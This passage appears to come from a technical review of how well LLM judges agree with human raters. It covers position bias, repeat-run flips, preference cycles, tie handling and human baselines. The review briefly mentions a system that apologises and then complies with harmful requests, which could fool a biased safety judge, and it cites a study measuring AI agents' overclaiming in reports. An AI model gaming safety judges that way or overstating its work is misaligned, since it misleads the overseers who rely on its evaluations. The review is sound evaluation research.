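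Directly calibrating the probability of acceptance reduced the error to 0.1 points or less, but using the labelled sample's acceptance rate without the judge did about as well. The calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. A judge's scores can therefore give the right overall pass rate while being of little use for deciding which responses should pass.

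#### Errors that differ between systems

Suppose a judge passes 95% of good outputs and fails 75% of bad ones. If x is the true share of good outputs, the share that the judge passes is

0.95x + 0.25(1 − x)

A system with 60% good outputs gets a measured pass rate of 67%, and one with 70% gets 74%. The judge overstates both rates and shrinks the difference between the systems from 10 points to 7. Collot and colleagues show that a judge always multiplies the true difference by g + b − 1, where g is the share of good outputs it passes and b is the share of bad outputs it fails. Here that factor is 0.7. An evaluator who knows g and b can calculate the true rate of 60% from the measured 67%.

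A correction based on one system's outputs could be wrong for another's, because the judge may have different error rates for the two. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge tends to accept a wrong answer when it would have given the same one.

The error can also differ between criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human and automated scores for customer-service conversations. In the telecom conversations, two judges scored user experience about twice as high as people did but scored the safety of irreversible actions at a quarter of the human score or less, so no single correction could fix both.

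### When order is enough

Triplet ranking agreement discards the size of the differences between outputs. This is harmless if the team only uses the order, for example to pick the better of two answers to show a user.

There is a case for checking order before per-item accuracy. People differ in how strict they are, so a judge can disagree with one person's scores just because it is as strict as someone else. A few human labels can also often correct a judge that is consistently too harsh, but if it gives two outputs the same score, no rule for converting its scores can show which one is better.

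Agreement on order is not enough when someone applies a threshold, such as publishing only answers that score at least 4, or reports an average. For example, a claim that a new method improves quality by 3.45 points requires the judge's points to mean roughly what a person's would.

A system can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Suppose system X beats system Y by half a point on nine questions and loses by eight points on the tenth. X wins 90% of the comparisons, but Y's average is 0.35 points higher. If X's tenth answer contains dangerous medical advice, the average is the better guide, and a judge could order all ten pairs correctly while its scores fail to show how bad that answer is.

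Some evaluations therefore require both kinds of agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first tested whether judges' scores correlated strongly with human scores and then used Cohen's kappa to test whether the judges agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with one another. Of 54 judges, 36 passed the first test and 27 passed both.

An evaluator who plans to report a pass rate, the share of responses accepted, should choose the judge whose pass rate is most accurate. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly split their tasks in half, chose a judge on one half and tested it on the other. Choosing the judge with the best half-credit agreement gave an average pass-rate error of 10.5 percentage points. Choosing the one with the most accurate pass rate reduced that error to 5.8 points and lowered half-credit agreement by only 1.8 points. Choosing the judge whose average score was closest to the workers'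 did worst, because it always selected GPT-OSS-120B, whose error was 17.3 points.

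## How inconsistent judges distort the result

An inconsistent judge may pick output A over B once and B over A another time, and one of those verdicts must disagree with the human order. An evaluator can therefore put an upper limit on a judge's agreement with annotators before collecting any human labels. If a judge compares every pair twice and contradicts itself on 20% of them, its average agreement across the two runs can't exceed 90%. But a judge that never contradicts itself can still disagree with the annotators on every pair.

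| Inconsistency | Test | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Changed verdicts on repeated runs | Send the judge the identical request again | One call per pair |
| Changed verdicts after a position swap | Ask about the same two outputs in the opposite order | One call per pair |
| Cycles | Compare all three pairs of a three-output triplet | None, if the judge already compares all three |
| Conflict between scores and comparisons | Score each output separately and check whether the winner scores higher | One call per output |

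### Changed verdicts on repeated runs

Language models normally choose their words partly at random. Evaluators try to prevent this by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model take the most likely word each time, but verdicts can still change. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, ran 11 judges repeatedly at temperature zero on pairs of responses to safety-related requests. Between 0% and 5.7% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. This happens partly because servers process requests from many users in batches, and different batches cause tiny differences in the arithmetic. These differences can change the verdict when the judge rates two outputs almost equally.

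Suppose a judge has a stable order, meaning the verdict it gives most often on each pair, and that this order agrees with people on a share a of pairs. Each single verdict departs from the stable order with probability p. A verdict then matches the human order if the stable order is right and the verdict doesn't flip, or if the stable order is wrong and the verdict does flip:

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p

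With a = 0.9 and p = 0.1, expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. Rewriting the formula as ½ + (a − ½)(1 − 2p) shows that flips reduce the judge's margin over guessing, here from 40 percentage points to 32. Testing more pairs would estimate the 82% more precisely but wouldn't move it towards 90%.

Running the judge three times and taking the majority verdict recovers most of the loss. The majority differs from the stable order only if at least two of the three verdicts flip, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 2.8%. Expected agreement rises to 87.8%. Five runs raise it to 89.3%, but more runs can't raise it above 90%, because a majority vote repeats the judge's stable mistakes.

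This calculation assumes that every pair is equally likely to flip. Suppose instead that the judge never flips on 80% of pairs, where it agrees with people 90% of the time, and orders the other 20% at random. Agreement on a single run is again 82%, and the average flip rate is again 10%. But a majority vote of any size also gives 82%, because the randomly ordered pairs have no stable order to recover.

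Flips cluster on certain pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. The average flip rate, meaning the share of verdicts that differed from the most common one for that pair, was 13.6%. The median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but 28% of pairs had a flip rate above 20%. If every pair had flipped at the average rate, the majority verdict from three runs would have matched the 50-run verdict about 95% of the time. Reaching 95% took 11 runs. These flip rates are probably higher than most evaluators would see, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, used a temperature of 1 and randomized the order of the answers, so a preference for one position could have caused some of the flips.

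Judges also differ widely in how consistent they are. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four recent judges ten times each at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the comparisons where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, its flip rate was about 40%, which implies that its verdict never changed on nearly nine in ten comparisons.

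Random flips affect a ranking of systems less than they affect agreement. When Ayyagari ranked ten chatbots by their overall results, Gemini's flips mostly cancelled out, and the sets of top-ranked chatbots were the same in all ten runs. With the noisier Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs. Flips don't cancel out in the same way when an evaluator measures agreement, because a flip on a pair that the judge usually gets right always loses the judge a point.

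Some recent judges are so stable that repeating their judgments improves agreement very little. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 sorted 774 reports by AI agents into three categories, eight times each. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Comparing outputs is a different task, but a judge with a flip rate of 2.3% would lose less than two points of agreement in the example above.

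An evaluator can find out whether repetition is worthwhile by running the judge twice on a sample. The share of pairs on which the two runs differ is 2p(1 − p), not p, because they differ whenever exactly one of them flips. For p = 10%, that is 18%. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per pair. A majority of three takes fewer, because a third run is needed only if the first two disagree. With p = 10%, that happens on 18% of pairs, so the average is 2.18 runs per pair.

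The reported figure should match how the team will use the judge. If the team will run the judge once per pair, 82% is the correct figure in this example, even though a majority vote would score higher. Flips also happen mostly on close pairs, where a wrong choice may matter little.

### Changed verdicts after a position swap

Many judges tend to favour whichever output comes first, or whichever comes second. If an evaluator shows such a judge each pair in only one order, the agreement score can be almost anything, depending on which output comes first. For example, a judge that always picks the first output scores 100% on strict agreement if the test file lists the human-preferred output first in every pair, and 50% if it does so in half of them.

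This judge contradicts itself on every pair when the positions are swapped. But swap conflicts can have other causes, and a judge with no position preference and a flip rate of 10% would still contradict itself on 18% of swaps. To separate the two causes, an evaluator can compare the conflict rate after swaps with the rate on identical repeats, and check whether the conflicts favour one position.

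*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced Sage, a test suite of 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, and the 13 judges contradicted themselves on 7% to 28% of pairs. In the hard version, one model wrote all six answers, and the judges contradicted themselves on 25% to 57% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge in both versions.

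Twenty graduate-level annotators also compared answers to 50 of the questions. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs in the easy version and 33.2% in the hard one, where they conflicted less often than ten of the 13 judges. Different people saw the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between annotators, and each person's own consistency was probably better than they suggest. A fair comparison for the models would compare one model's verdict in the first order with another model's verdict in the second.

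#### Recording a swap conflict as a tie

Evaluators often record a tie when swapping the order of two outputs changes the judge's verdict. A judge that always picks the first output then ends up with a tie on every pair. It gets 0% strict, 50% half-credit and 100% relaxed agreement, the same as a judge that gives every output the same score.

Half-credit agreement is not inflated in this way. If the judge has to pick a winner each time, a swap conflict consists of one right verdict and one wrong one, which average to half a point. Half-credit agreement therefore equals the average of the agreement scores for the two orders.

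Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, used this rule to test four small open models on search results. The models had to choose the more relevant of two passages for a query, and people had already graded the passages. For one set of queries, the published shares of right, tied and reversed pairs give these results:

| Judge | Tied after swap | Strict | Relaxed | Half-credit |
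|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.0% | 57.6% | 89.5% | 73.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.6% | 56.5% | 92.1% | 74.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 45.4% | 50.6% | 96.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.7% | 50.4% | 94.1% | 72.2% |

Llama has the highest strict agreement and the lowest relaxed agreement. Qwen has the highest relaxed agreement, largely because it contradicted itself most often. The four models are within about two points of each other on half-credit agreement.

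Across both query sets, the published tie rates range from 23.8% to 45.4%. The lowest figure is probably a misprint, because Llama's three shares for that set total only 94%. A tie rate of 29.8% would bring them to 100%.

In about three quarters of the ties, the model chose a different passage when the order was reversed, and gave each choice a probability above 95%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models rarely prefer a worse passage and mostly fail to identify the better one. But recording these contradictory choices as ties hides the difference between a judge that rates two passages as equally good and one that strongly prefers a passage because of its position.

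#### Adding the probabilities from both orders

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, propose settling swap conflicts by averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, and a 30% chance when A comes second. The two verdicts conflict, but A's average is 60%, so A wins. This needs no more calls than an ordinary swap, although the judge's provider has to reveal the probabilities.

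Adding the probabilities instead of recording conflicts as ties raised the share of the judge's verdicts that exactly matched the reference order from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the improvement is automatic, because this measure, like strict agreement, gives no credit for ties.

The method also has less information for choosing a winner when the judge is very confident in both orders but picks a different output each time. If it gives A 97% in first position and 4% in second, A wins by an average of 50.5% to 49.5%, and a slight numerical change could reverse the result.

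#### When a tie is the right verdict

Whether a judge should call a tie depends on the pair. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, distinguish ties between equivalent outputs, ties on differences so slight that people also mostly tie, and ties on differences that people clearly see. They studied judges that favour answers with citations. On one set of questions, when two answers had the same content but only one displayed sources, GPT-5.5 chose the one with sources 85.8% of the time when it should have called a tie.

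Zhao and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the judge to ignore citations, using five increasingly strict sets of instructions. They tested these on 100 pairs of correct answers in which only one answer had citations, and that answer omitted or weakened a step in the evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs.

Under the loosest instructions, GPT-5.5 always chose the complete answer. Under the strictest, which Zhao and colleagues intended as a stress test, it did so only 2% of the time and declared a tie in nearly all other cases. Relaxed agreement would have stayed near 100% throughout, because the judge almost never chose the worse answer. Milder instructions also made judges somewhat less likely to choose the complete answer. When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79.0%.

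A test containing only obvious errors would not have revealed the problem, because the judges still chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was wrong. An evaluator who changes a judge's instructions to remove a bias should therefore measure strict agreement again on pairs with moderate differences.

Zhao and colleagues avoided most of the unwanted ties by splitting the task into two calls. The first removes the citations but records what evidence each answer contains and lacks, and the second compares these records. This way, five judges chose the complete answer 96.5% to 100% of the time. The two calls cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, or about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. The first call does part of the judging by noting missing evidence, so the results don't show how much the separate comparison contributes.

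### Cycles

A cycle occurs when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If people rank the outputs A, B, C, this cycle matches the human order on two of the three pairs. The opposite cycle, in which the judge prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, matches the human order on one pair.

Pair-level agreement can't reveal either cycle, because a judge with the consistent ranking B, A, C also gets two of the three pairs right. Whole-triplet agreement counts both cycles as wrong if it checks all three pairs, but it also counts the ranking B, A, C as wrong. To measure cycles, an evaluator has to count them separately.

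Cycles need not lower pair-level agreement much. Each cycle contains at least one wrong verdict out of three, so if a share c of triplets contain cycles, agreement can't exceed 1 − c/3. With cycles in 8% of triplets, agreement could still reach 97%. Cycles are more of a problem in practice for someone who needs to rank three outputs, because a cycle doesn't provide a ranking.

#### How many cycles random flips produce

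Random flips in a judge's verdicts can turn a consistent ranking into a cycle. Suppose a judge's stable order is A, B, C, and each of the three pairwise verdicts flips independently with probability p. A cycle results if only the verdict on A and C flips, which has probability p(1 − p)², or if the other two verdicts flip and that one doesn't, which has probability p²(1 − p). The total probability of a cycle is therefore p(1 − p). A flip rate of 10% gives cycles in 9% of triplets, and a judge that guesses at random (p = 50%) produces them in 25%.

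*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two OpenAI models compare chatbots' responses to instructions from AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark with varied tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced cycles on 21% to 23% of instructions, close to the rate expected from guessing. GPT-4 Turbo produced them on 4.0% of instructions when the three chatbots differed clearly in ability and 8.5% when they were similar.

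Independent flip rates of about 4% and 9% would be enough to produce GPT-4 Turbo's cycles. But Xu and colleagues had already averaged the judge's preferences over both orders, with two calls for each. Some cycles also remained on instructions where none of the three preferences changed when the order of the outputs was swapped, so position can't have caused all of them.

A judge may also produce cycles because it applies different criteria to different pairs. It might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is shorter. An evaluator can check for this by repeating the three comparisons, since a cycle caused by shifting criteria will tend to come back, while one caused by random flips will usually disappear.

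Sage also measures how far a judge's verdicts are from forming a ranking. For each question, it finds the smallest number of the 30 verdicts (15 pairs, each in two orders) that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed an average of 1.09 changes per question in the easy version and 4.08 in the hard one.

Nearly all of these changes come from swap conflicts. Two contradictory verdicts on the same pair can't both fit a ranking, so each conflict requires at least one change. Gemini averaged 1.08 conflicts per question in the easy version and 3.75 in the hard one. Contradictions between different pairs added only 0.01 and 0.33 further changes. High scores on this measure are therefore weak evidence that a judge's preferences form cycles.

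#### Removing cycles

Xu and colleagues found that averaging GPT-4 Turbo's judgments over both presentation orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than choosing one order at random. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria also reduced them slightly. Letting it declare ties made cycles more common, and so did asking it to reason step by step, even though the reasoning reduced its position bias.

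Combining the verdicts into one score per output can remove any cycles that remain. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with a probability of 90%, B to C with 90% and C to A with 55%. Adding up each output's probabilities of winning gives 1.35 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.65 for C. The ranking is therefore A, B, C, which overrules the weakest verdict, C over A. If the judge names only the winner of each pair, each output in the cycle has one win and all three tie.

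Benchmarks often compare every chatbot with one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues tried each of 20 chatbots as that opponent, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank throughout. They instead compared every chatbot with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength that predicts how often it beats the others. The rank correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes rose from 0.950 to 0.964.

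That is a small gain for a lot of extra work. Comparing 20 chatbots with one another takes 190 pairings, while comparing them with one fixed opponent takes 19 or 20. Xu and colleagues also propose a method that needs fewer pairings. It chooses opponents of similar strength, so adding a chatbot to a leaderboard of 20 takes five pairings, and it gave nearly the same rankings.

Adding probabilities from both orders also makes verdicts more coherent. For Llama 3.1 70B, Wang, Song and colleagues found that the share of five-response sets containing a contradiction fell from 15.2% to 4.4%, but the share of verdicts matching the reference rose by only 1.2 percentage points. Their count of contradictions includes cases in which the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, which aren't necessarily errors because small differences can add up.

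### Conflicts between scores and direct comparisons

A judge can score output A a 4 and output B a 3, then choose B when comparing them directly. This distorts the result only if an evaluator checks the judge in one format and a team uses it in the other. Suppose the two formats pick opposite winners on 15% of pairs, and the judge's scores agree with people on 85%. Its direct comparisons could then agree with people on anywhere from 70% to 100% of pairs, depending on which format matches people's choices when the two conflict.

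Published rates of conflict between a judge's scores and its pairwise preferences are high, but they include ties as well as opposite winners. Wang, Song and colleagues found conflicts on 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o, using scores from 1 to 5. They count a conflict whenever one format gives a tie and the other picks a winner, which is bound to happen often on a five-point scale. Scoring both outputs 4 and then preferring A is a much milder conflict than preferring the output with the lower score.

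When GPT-5-Chat judged pairs of answers in Sage, the answer it scored higher also won its direct comparison in 77.7% of pairs in the easy version and 41.5% in the hard version. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 68.5% and 32.5%. Picking winners at random would produce a match half the time, so ties probably account for many of the mismatches in the hard version. An evaluator should report opposite winners separately from pairs where only one method gives a tie, because only opposite winners show that the judge's scores and direct comparisons contradict each other.

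The two answers in Yagubyan's pairs received average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, yet the judges often consistently chose one of them in direct comparisons. Yagubyan thinks direct comparison exaggerates small differences. The scores could also hide real differences, since two very good answers have little room to differ near the top of the scale. We would need human labels to tell which format is right.

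Using probability-weighted average scores on a 100-point scale reduces the conflicts, partly because averages rarely tie. The conflict rate fell from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o.

### Making the judge itself more consistent

The methods so far combine several verdicts from the same judge. An evaluator can also change the judge or its instructions, and Sage compares several ways of doing so.

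The judge can write a list of criteria for each question and use the same list for every pair of answers. This reduced swap conflicts by 16.1% in relative terms, which supports the idea that judges shift their criteria between pairs. It adds only one call to the 30 that each question already requires.

Panels of three models improved consistency less for the number of calls they required. A panel of strong models gave contradictory judgments on 6.7% of pairs in the easy version, compared with 7.2% for its best member, and on 24.5% in the hard version, compared with 25.0%. This small improvement required roughly three times as many calls. Using a panel of weaker models lowered the rate from 13.3% to 11.6% in the easy version, but Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was more consistent.

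Having copies of a model debate before giving a verdict usually made the verdicts less consistent. For a small Qwen model, swap conflicts in the easy version rose from 12.9% to 33.4%. For a larger Qwen model, however, they fell from 64.9% to 51.8% in the hard version.

Training small models as judges usually helped, but not enough to match the best general models. In the hard version, this training reduced one 7-billion-parameter model's conflicts from 81.5% of pairs to 52.8%.

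Testing for these faults costs much less than collecting human labels. A full run of Sage takes 19,500 verdicts and costs less than $7 with an inexpensive model. Having people do the same work on the hard version would cost an estimated $82,000 or so. An evaluator can therefore reject very inconsistent judges before paying anyone to rank outputs.

### A consistent judge can still be wrong

Inconsistent judges tend to be less accurate. Across the 13 judges in Sage, the rate of swap conflicts had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with known correct preferences. But this correlation doesn't guarantee that any particular consistent judge is accurate.

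A consistent judge can still agree poorly with human raters, as Tiwari (2026) found in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. Nine people and two small open models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340 respectively, so the more consistent judge correlated less with the human ratings. Llama's scores were also 23 points higher than the human scores on average.

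Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because the average correlation between two annotators was 0.967. The study used old, small judges and answers from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so it is weak evidence of how accurate recent judges are. But it does show why repeated runs can't replace human labels, since in the formula for repeated runs, agreement is nearly equal to a when the flip rate is near zero, and a can be low.

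A judge can also be consistent because it reacts to the same superficial feature every time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology to the beginning of a response, left the rest unchanged, and asked the judge which version was safer. The right verdict was a tie, because any harmful content was still there. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with the apology by 97 percentage points. Mixtral 8x7B favoured it by 40 points, although it was the only judge whose verdicts never changed on repeated runs.

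Other features had smaller or opposite effects. Several judges marked responses down for citing a made-up authority, and lengthening a response by rewording it had little effect in realistic comparisons. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added apologies to all of one model's responses in such comparisons, its win rate changed by up to 15 points. Changing the order of the responses shifted win rates by up to 29 points.

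High agreement with people doesn't rule out this kind of bias. Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs only the safer response contains an apology, and in the other 20 only the less safe one does. A judge that always picks the response with an apology would agree with people on 80% of pairs, compared with 62% to 71% for the 11 judges on the study's real pairs. But that judge would fail on a new system that apologises and then complies with harmful requests.

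Repeated runs and position swaps can't detect whether an apology sways a judge, because the apology stays with its response. An evaluator has to edit the outputs in ways that shouldn't affect their quality and count how many verdicts change. Combining judges with opposite biases can help. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose three models partly because some of their biases pointed in opposite directions, and took the majority verdict. This panel was much less sensitive to superficial features than most single judges, but apologies and position still affected its verdicts. It also needs three calls for every comparison.

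## Allowing for human disagreement and sampling error

Annotators make mistakes, so even a judge that orders every pair correctly will disagree with some of their labels. The level of agreement between two people shows how well another person would score against those labels. Evaluators often treat it as the highest score a judge could reach, but a good judge can beat it.

### What a perfect judge would score

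Suppose every pair has one correct order, and two annotators each find it independently with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree on 80% of pairs, q is (1 + √0.6)/2, or 88.7%. A judge that was always right would therefore match each annotator on 88.7% of pairs, which is more often than the annotators match each other.

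By the same calculation as for three runs of a judge, the majority vote of three such annotators is right on q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or 96.5%, of pairs, so a perfect judge would match it that often. The same reasoning gives the expected scores of less accurate judges:

| Share of pairs the judge orders correctly | Agreement with one annotator | Agreement with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.7% | 96.5% |
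| 95% | 84.9% | 91.8% |
| 88.7% (as good as one annotator) | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| 80% | 73.2% | 77.9% |

A judge as accurate as one annotator agrees with another annotator on 80% of pairs and with the majority of three annotators on 86%. A judge that matches the majority on 84% of pairs is therefore slightly less accurate than a single annotator, but it would appear more accurate if an evaluator compared its score with the 80% agreement between annotators.

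These figures assume that annotators are equally reliable, make independent errors, and are equally likely to be wrong on every pair. In practice, some pairs are much harder than others. In an extreme case, annotators might all agree on 60% of pairs and choose at random on the other 40%. Two annotators would again agree on 80% of pairs, but no judge can match random choices more than half the time on average, so 80% is the ceiling in this case.

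Most data will fall between these two cases. If annotators choose independently on each pair, 80% agreement between them means the best possible judge would match a single annotator on between 80% and 88.7% of pairs. Having five or more people label the same pairs shows which end of that range the data is closer to. If they are unanimous on most pairs and evenly split on the rest, a judge can't do much better than 80%.

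Shared bias is a bigger problem because it makes annotators agree for the wrong reasons. Suppose every annotator prefers a worse answer on 10% of pairs because it is longer, and two annotators agree on 80% of all pairs. A judge that always picks the better answer would match a single annotator on 78.5% of pairs. A judge that shares the bias but picks the better answer on the other pairs would score 88.5%. Adding annotators reduces random error but doesn't correct a bias they all share, so taking a majority of three raises the scores to 86.0% and 96.0% and leaves the biased judge ten points ahead.

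### Comparing the judge with a person fairly

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the wrong human baseline can make an automated judge look better than it is. The paper reanalyses three studies in which people and language models rated code summaries, code readability, and commit messages (the notes programmers write to explain a change). It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

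Six people rated how well each of 400 commit messages explained the reason for a change. GPT-4's agreement with their median rating was 0.75, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.69. But the median is less noisy than any one person's rating. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, agreement rose to 0.78, slightly above GPT-4's.

The difference was larger on the 200 messages whose ratings spanned at least two points. On these, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. But the raters averaged 0.57 when each was compared with the median of the others, and the remaining difference of 0.06 could be due to chance.

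#### Selecting pairs by how much people agree

Looking at contested items separately also biases the comparison in the judge's favor. Items count as contested because their human raters disagreed, so agreement between those raters is necessarily low. The judge's ratings played no part in choosing the items, so the selection doesn't lower its agreement in the same way.

He and colleagues tested this by putting a person in the judge's place. Each code summary had three ratings, so they used two to decide which summaries were contested and treated the third as the judge's. In rating how well the summaries covered the code, this human judge beat the human baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo beat the same raters by less, 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. A model's lead on contested items is therefore weak evidence that it judges them better than people do.

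Filtering for consensus has the opposite effect. If an evaluator keeps only the items on which all six raters agree, human agreement is perfect by definition. When He and colleagues instead selected commit messages on which five raters agreed, the sixth rater's agreement with them was 0.93 on one criterion and 0.76 on the other. GPT-4 still scored lower on both, but the gap was smaller than when human agreement was fixed at 1.00.

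An evaluator can use the same approach for ordered pairs. The evaluator sets one annotator aside, selects pairs using the other annotators' labels, and scores both the judge and the excluded annotator against the majority of the others. Repeating this for each annotator gives a human score that the evaluator can fairly compare with the judge's.

Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below this kind of human baseline on all nine comparisons, though not always by a clear margin. Newer models were not consistently better. When judging the reasons given in commit messages, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64, below GPT-4's 0.75. This kind of agreement also falls when a judge is stricter or more lenient than people, so these scores may understate how well the newer models order messages.

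#### Giving contested items less weight

He and colleagues also propose a score that keeps contested items but gives them less weight. An item's weight is the average distance between random scores and the human ratings, minus the average distance between the human ratings themselves. If all scores from 1 to 5 are equally common, ratings of 5, 5 and 5 give a weight of 2, and ratings of 4, 4 and 3 give 0.67. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 are further from each other, on average, than from random scores, so the item gets no weight.

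The judge then gets 0 if it is no closer to the raters than random scores are, and 1 if it is as close to them as they are to one another. On code readability, two methods that combine several verdicts from GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.09 and 1.13, which shows again that human agreement isn't an upper limit. This doesn't show that the methods judge readability better than people do, because a score near the middle of a spread-out group is often closer to its members than they are to one another.

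### When the human figure may include ties

*ReFigBench*, the benchmark of rebuilt scientific figures, shows how ties can make a human comparison hard to interpret. Its judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with people on 72.4% of the 2,990 slide comparisons in which they picked a winner. People called a tie in another 1,280 comparisons. They agreed with one another on only 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person compared.

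The researchers conclude that the judge agrees with a person more often (72.4%) than two people agree with each other (59.1%). This may be wrong, because the judge's figure leaves out every comparison that a person tied, and the researchers don't state whether the human figure counts it as disagreement when one person calls a tie and the other picks a winner. If the human figure includes ties, the judge's figure should too.

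With ties included, the judge does worse than the annotators. The researchers counted the judge's scores as tied when they differed by at most 0, 2 or 5 points out of 100. Its agreement with people over the three possible verdicts was 51.2%, 52.6% and 50.9% respectively. The threshold made almost no difference, which suggests that the judge often gave two outputs close scores when people preferred one of them.

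The reliability formula is another reason for doubt. If two people who always pick a winner agree on 59.1% of pairs, the simple model implies that each finds the correct order 71.3% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then match them on 71.3% of pairs, slightly less than this judge's 72.4%. Sampling error could explain the discrepancy, because with 154 pairs the 95% confidence interval for human agreement is about 51% to 67%. The overlapping pairs might also have been unusually hard.

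Ties could easily explain the low human figure. Suppose 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a winner, as in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, and people marked 30% of the overlapping pairs as ties, as they did across all the slide comparisons. When both annotators picked a winner, they would then have agreed about 73% of the time, almost exactly as often as the judge agreed with them. This rough estimate shows how much the human figure could depend on the treatment of ties, which one sentence could have clarified.

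The diffusion study avoids this problem by scoring people and judges in the same way. If one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner, they get half credit for agreement. Scores are then corrected for chance, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. Each of the five annotators was compared with the other four, and their scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.41, with an average of 0.34. The best judge scored 0.32, so it agreed with the annotators about as well as a typical annotator did.

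One annotator scored 0.41, above the human average, so a judge presumably could too, although the researchers call human disagreement the ceiling on this task. The human scores also depend on who counts as an annotator. The researchers left out a sixth person who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves, which probably raised the average.

### Agreement by margin

One overall percentage combines verdicts the judge was nearly sure of with others that could have gone either way. For the 2,990 slide comparisons with a human winner, *ReFigBench* reports agreement by the size of the judge's margin, both for one run of the judge and for the average of three:

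| Difference between the judge's scores | Comparisons, one run | Agreement, one run | Comparisons, three-run average | Agreement, three-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% | 395 | 53.2% |
| 2 to under 5 | 610 | 58.2% | 624 | 60.7% |
| 5 to under 10 | 816 | 70.2% | 842 | 75.7% |
| 10 or more | 1,258 | 87.0% | 1,090 | 90.9% |

A team can use these figures to decide when to trust the judge. If the judge's scores for two slides differ by ten points or more, its choice will probably match a person's. If they differ by less than two, the team should call it a tie or ask a person, because the judge's score for the same slide typically varied by three or four points between runs.

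The one-run figures cover all 2,990 comparisons and have no separate category for equal scores, so they apparently count equal scores as failures. The 46.7% in the first row therefore doesn't mean that the judge was worse than guessing on close pairs. Averaging three runs raised overall agreement from 72.4% to 75.1%, but part of that increase comes from leaving out 39 comparisons in which the average scores were equal. Counting those ties as failures gives 74.1%.

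The table can't show how much of the disagreement on close pairs comes from judge error, because people may also have struggled to choose between slides that the judge scored almost equally. To separate the two, an evaluator would need labels from several people in every row, and 154 overlapping pairs are too few to split four ways.

Agreement also depended on whether the slides came from different AI systems. The judge matched people on 75.3% of comparisons between different systems, but on only 65.1% of comparisons between two ways of running the same system. Someone using the judge to choose between settings for one system should expect agreement closer to 65.1%.

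### When either answer is acceptable

The calculations so far treat disagreement as error, but sometimes an annotator would accept either answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that making annotators choose one answer in such cases can lead evaluators to pick the wrong judge.

Suppose people and a judge both mark the same 30% of pairs as ones that either answer could reasonably win. When forced to choose, people tend to pick the shorter answer, but the judge always picks the longer one. If people always picked the shorter one, the judge's agreement couldn't exceed 70%, even though it identifies the same pairs as debatable. A less careful judge that favours short answers could easily score higher.

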